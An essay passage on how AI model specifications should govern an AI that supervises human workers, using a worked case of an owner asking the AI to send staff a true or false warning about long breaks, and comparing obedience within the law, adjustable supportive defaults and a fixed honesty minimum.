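None of the five main sections of OpenAI's current specification is about managing people. Its rule on skills begins with a user who asks for help, and its passage on judgement begins with a user who is about to do something she may regret. OpenAI's 2025 definition of a user included the example of a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's constitution discusses directing other AI agents, to whom Claude should relate as an operator or user relates to Claude. It has no equivalent guidance for directing human staff, which is odd because Claude has already run a shop.

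One could try to fill the gap by extending the rules on advice, and some of them extend easily. A manager, like an adviser, should tell the truth, mention relevant facts the person may have missed, and ask when the person's wishes are unclear.

An AI supervisor can't leave decisions to workers the way an assistant leaves them to users. GPT can let a user send her angry email because the email is hers. If Ruth wants to skip the warehouse check, her AI supervisor can explain the reason for the check and listen to her objection, but letting her choose would mean abandoning the rule.

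A manager also needs rules that an adviser doesn't, because a manager can impose penalties. These rules require it to state openly what happens to people who disagree, keep a record of exceptions, and apply the same standard to every worker. Without them, a model could follow every principle of good advice in each message and still penalise a worker in May for something it had allowed in March.

### Examples with easy answers

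Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same response. These examples therefore don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Four of the examples that reporters and Mowshowitz describe fit this complaint fairly well:

- A user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should neither order it at once nor refuse, but ask whether she means to make an exception.
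- An agent pays a user's bills automatically. When the bank details on one of them change, it should ask before paying.
- A user has told GPT that she is pregnant. A message it drafts to her colleagues should not reveal this.
- A user is about to send an angry email. GPT can point out that she may regret it.

Hardly anyone would disagree with these answers. In each, GPT serves one person, nobody has power over her, and the only real conflict is between what she wants now and what she wanted earlier or will want later.

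The pregnancy example becomes hard if the user tells her AI supervisor about the pregnancy because she needs lighter parcels, and the employer, as developer, has told the model to report anything that may affect next quarter's staffing. Cornelißen explains that the Model Spec asks for "contextual integrity", so that information suited to one setting doesn't leak into another. That is a reason to keep the pregnancy private, but the chain of command favours reporting it unless the report would break a discrimination or privacy law. An example like this in the Model Spec would show developers and workers which consideration OpenAI puts first.

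Easy examples are useful because they show what a rule means when nothing competes with it, and a model that can't handle the lava cake example won't handle the pregnancy one. But Mowshowitz is right that they can't settle how much weight each rule has, which is what matters most to a worker. OpenAI has asked where people disagree with the balance in the new version, and they could usefully ask for a worked example of an AI supervisor.

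### A warning about long breaks

Suppose Ruth's shop gives its AI supervisor this order: "Warn the refund team that long breaks put their jobs at risk."

In one version of the case this is true. Under the shop's written rule, three breaks of more than 40 minutes in a month lead to a warning, and a second warning can lead to dismissal. The shop dismissed someone under the rule last year. The team needs to know this, and both specifications allow the message. Anthropic accepts an appeal to someone's self-interest when it is accurate and relevant, as this one is.

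The wording still matters. The model could write, "Long breaks put your job at risk. Don't test this." It could instead write, "As a reminder, three breaks of more than 40 minutes in a month lead to a warning, and a second warning can lead to dismissal. When two people are away at once, customers wait about twice as long. If you need a longer break for a medical or family reason, tell me or Daniel in the office beforehand." Both messages contain the threat, but Ruth can learn how to avoid it only from the longer one.

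In another version, the warning is false. The shop has no rule about breaks and the owner doesn't intend to dismiss anybody, but he or she thinks a scare would speed up the queue. Claude should refuse because the message deceives the team and manipulates them with a threat, and an operator can't order Claude to manipulate users that way. If the workers aren't users, the standard against deceiving third parties still applies.

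OpenAI's position is less clear. Honesty is one of the five values, so a model that knows the warning is false has good reason to object. But a developer can change most of the rules, including this one unless OpenAI treats honesty towards staff as one of the firm limits that protect people. OpenAI should treat it that way, because fear for one's job is a serious harm and an owner who wants shorter breaks can ask for them honestly.

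If Ruth is legally entitled to a 45-minute break, threatening to dismiss her for taking it may be unlawful in both versions, even if the shop would carry out the threat. OpenAI's root rules against breaking the law would then rule out the true warning as well.

Most real orders would fall somewhere between these versions. The shop may have a rule that it has never enforced, although people have taken hundreds of long breaks. "Your job is at risk" is then technically correct but misleading. Or the model may not know whether the warning is true, since it has only the owner's word. It could ask the owner which rule the warning refers to, which seems worth doing if the message could mislead 30 people. It could also write "The owner has asked me to tell you", so that Ruth at least knows whom to question.

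An owner who gets that question can make the warning true by adopting a rule the same day. Honesty alone doesn't prevent harsh management, but it does force the owner to put harsh rules in writing, where staff, unions and courts can see them.

### Three possible rules

Developers could respond to orders like this in at least three ways. They could train a model to obey the employer within the law, to be supportive unless the employer changes the setting, or to meet a minimum standard that no employer can remove.

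| Rule | The warning is true | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Obey within the law | Sends it in the owner's words | Sends it, unless deceiving staff in this way is illegal |
| Supportive by default, but adjustable | States the rule, the reason and the exceptions, unless the owner wants a bare threat | Objects, and sends it if the owner insists and honesty is adjustable |
| A fixed minimum | Sends it in any tone the owner likes, with the actual rule | Refuses |

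The best argument for obeying employers within the law is that a software company has no mandate to decide how they should manage. Employers have a right to manage, and they answer to courts, unions and potential workers for how they use it. Voters can change the legal limits by electing different legislators. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a version of this argument. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

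But workers have always relied on the people who carry out orders, as well as on employment law, for protection. A human supervisor told to frighten her team with a lie may refuse, forget, or quietly tell them it isn't true, though no statute requires this. An owner with a perfectly obedient AI supervisor can deceive 30 people, or 30,000, without anyone's cooperation. The law also has gaps, since neither the European rules on platform work nor California's new law covers the tone or honesty of ordinary messages in much detail.

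A supportive default that employers can adjust is closest to OpenAI's present approach. Its big advantage is that many employers will never change the setting. A shop that hasn't thought about style would get a supervisor that gives reasons and asks about problems, and its staff would benefit without any argument about rights. Employers could still change the default to suit their work or culture. A fire crew may want commands without reasons, and survey evidence suggests that what works in one country may work less well in another.

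Adjustability also guards against paternalism towards workers. Ruth may be tired of explanations and want a list of tasks. A supervisor that insisted on exploring her feelings about the warehouse check would be supportive in theory, but she would soon find it maddening. She should be able to turn the explanations off, and a developer could let her do this without asking the shop.

But an owner who wants to rule by fear is the most likely to change the default, and that owner's workers most need its protection. Ruth can't change it back, because the shop's instructions override hers, and she may not know that it changed.

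A fixed set of minimum protections, which could be short, would solve that problem. The model would never lie to a worker about what will happen to her, would admit to being an AI when asked, would tell her when it can't handle her request and who can, and would not invent urgency to make her comply. An honest employer would lose almost nothing. Anthropic's list already gives users most of these protections. To be of much use at work, they would have to cover anyone the model directs, whether she communicates with it by app, email or phone.

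The strongest objection is that the few developers who write the minimum would set terms for workplaces all over the world, with no election or appeal, and could add to the list whenever they liked. A model might also mistake a true warning for a bluff and withhold it from a worker, who then loses her job because she wasn't warned. And an employer who dislikes the minimum can switch to a model without one, or send the threat with ordinary software.

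These are good reasons to keep the list short and limit it to the model's own conduct. A ban on firm deadlines or strict break rules would interfere with decisions that belong to the employer, but a ban on lying by the model leaves the owner free to adopt, announce and enforce the rule, and even to send the false warning himself. The risk of wrongly withholding a true warning is smaller if the model must ask before refusing and tell the owner plainly when it has refused, so that someone else can pass the warning on.

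A fixed minimum is compatible with adjustable defaults. A developer could make honesty about consequences permanent and leave reasons, choices and tone as defaults, some for the employer to change and some for the worker. It is harder to decide whether help with keeping a skill should be fixed or adjustable. This help is too important to Ruth to leave entirely to a shop that gains from speed, but a fixed duty to make her practise would interfere with how the shop runs its queue and with her own wish to get home. A modest compromise would let the employer decide how much practice happens in working hours, but forbid the model to tell Ruth she is keeping up a skill when it has no evidence that she is.
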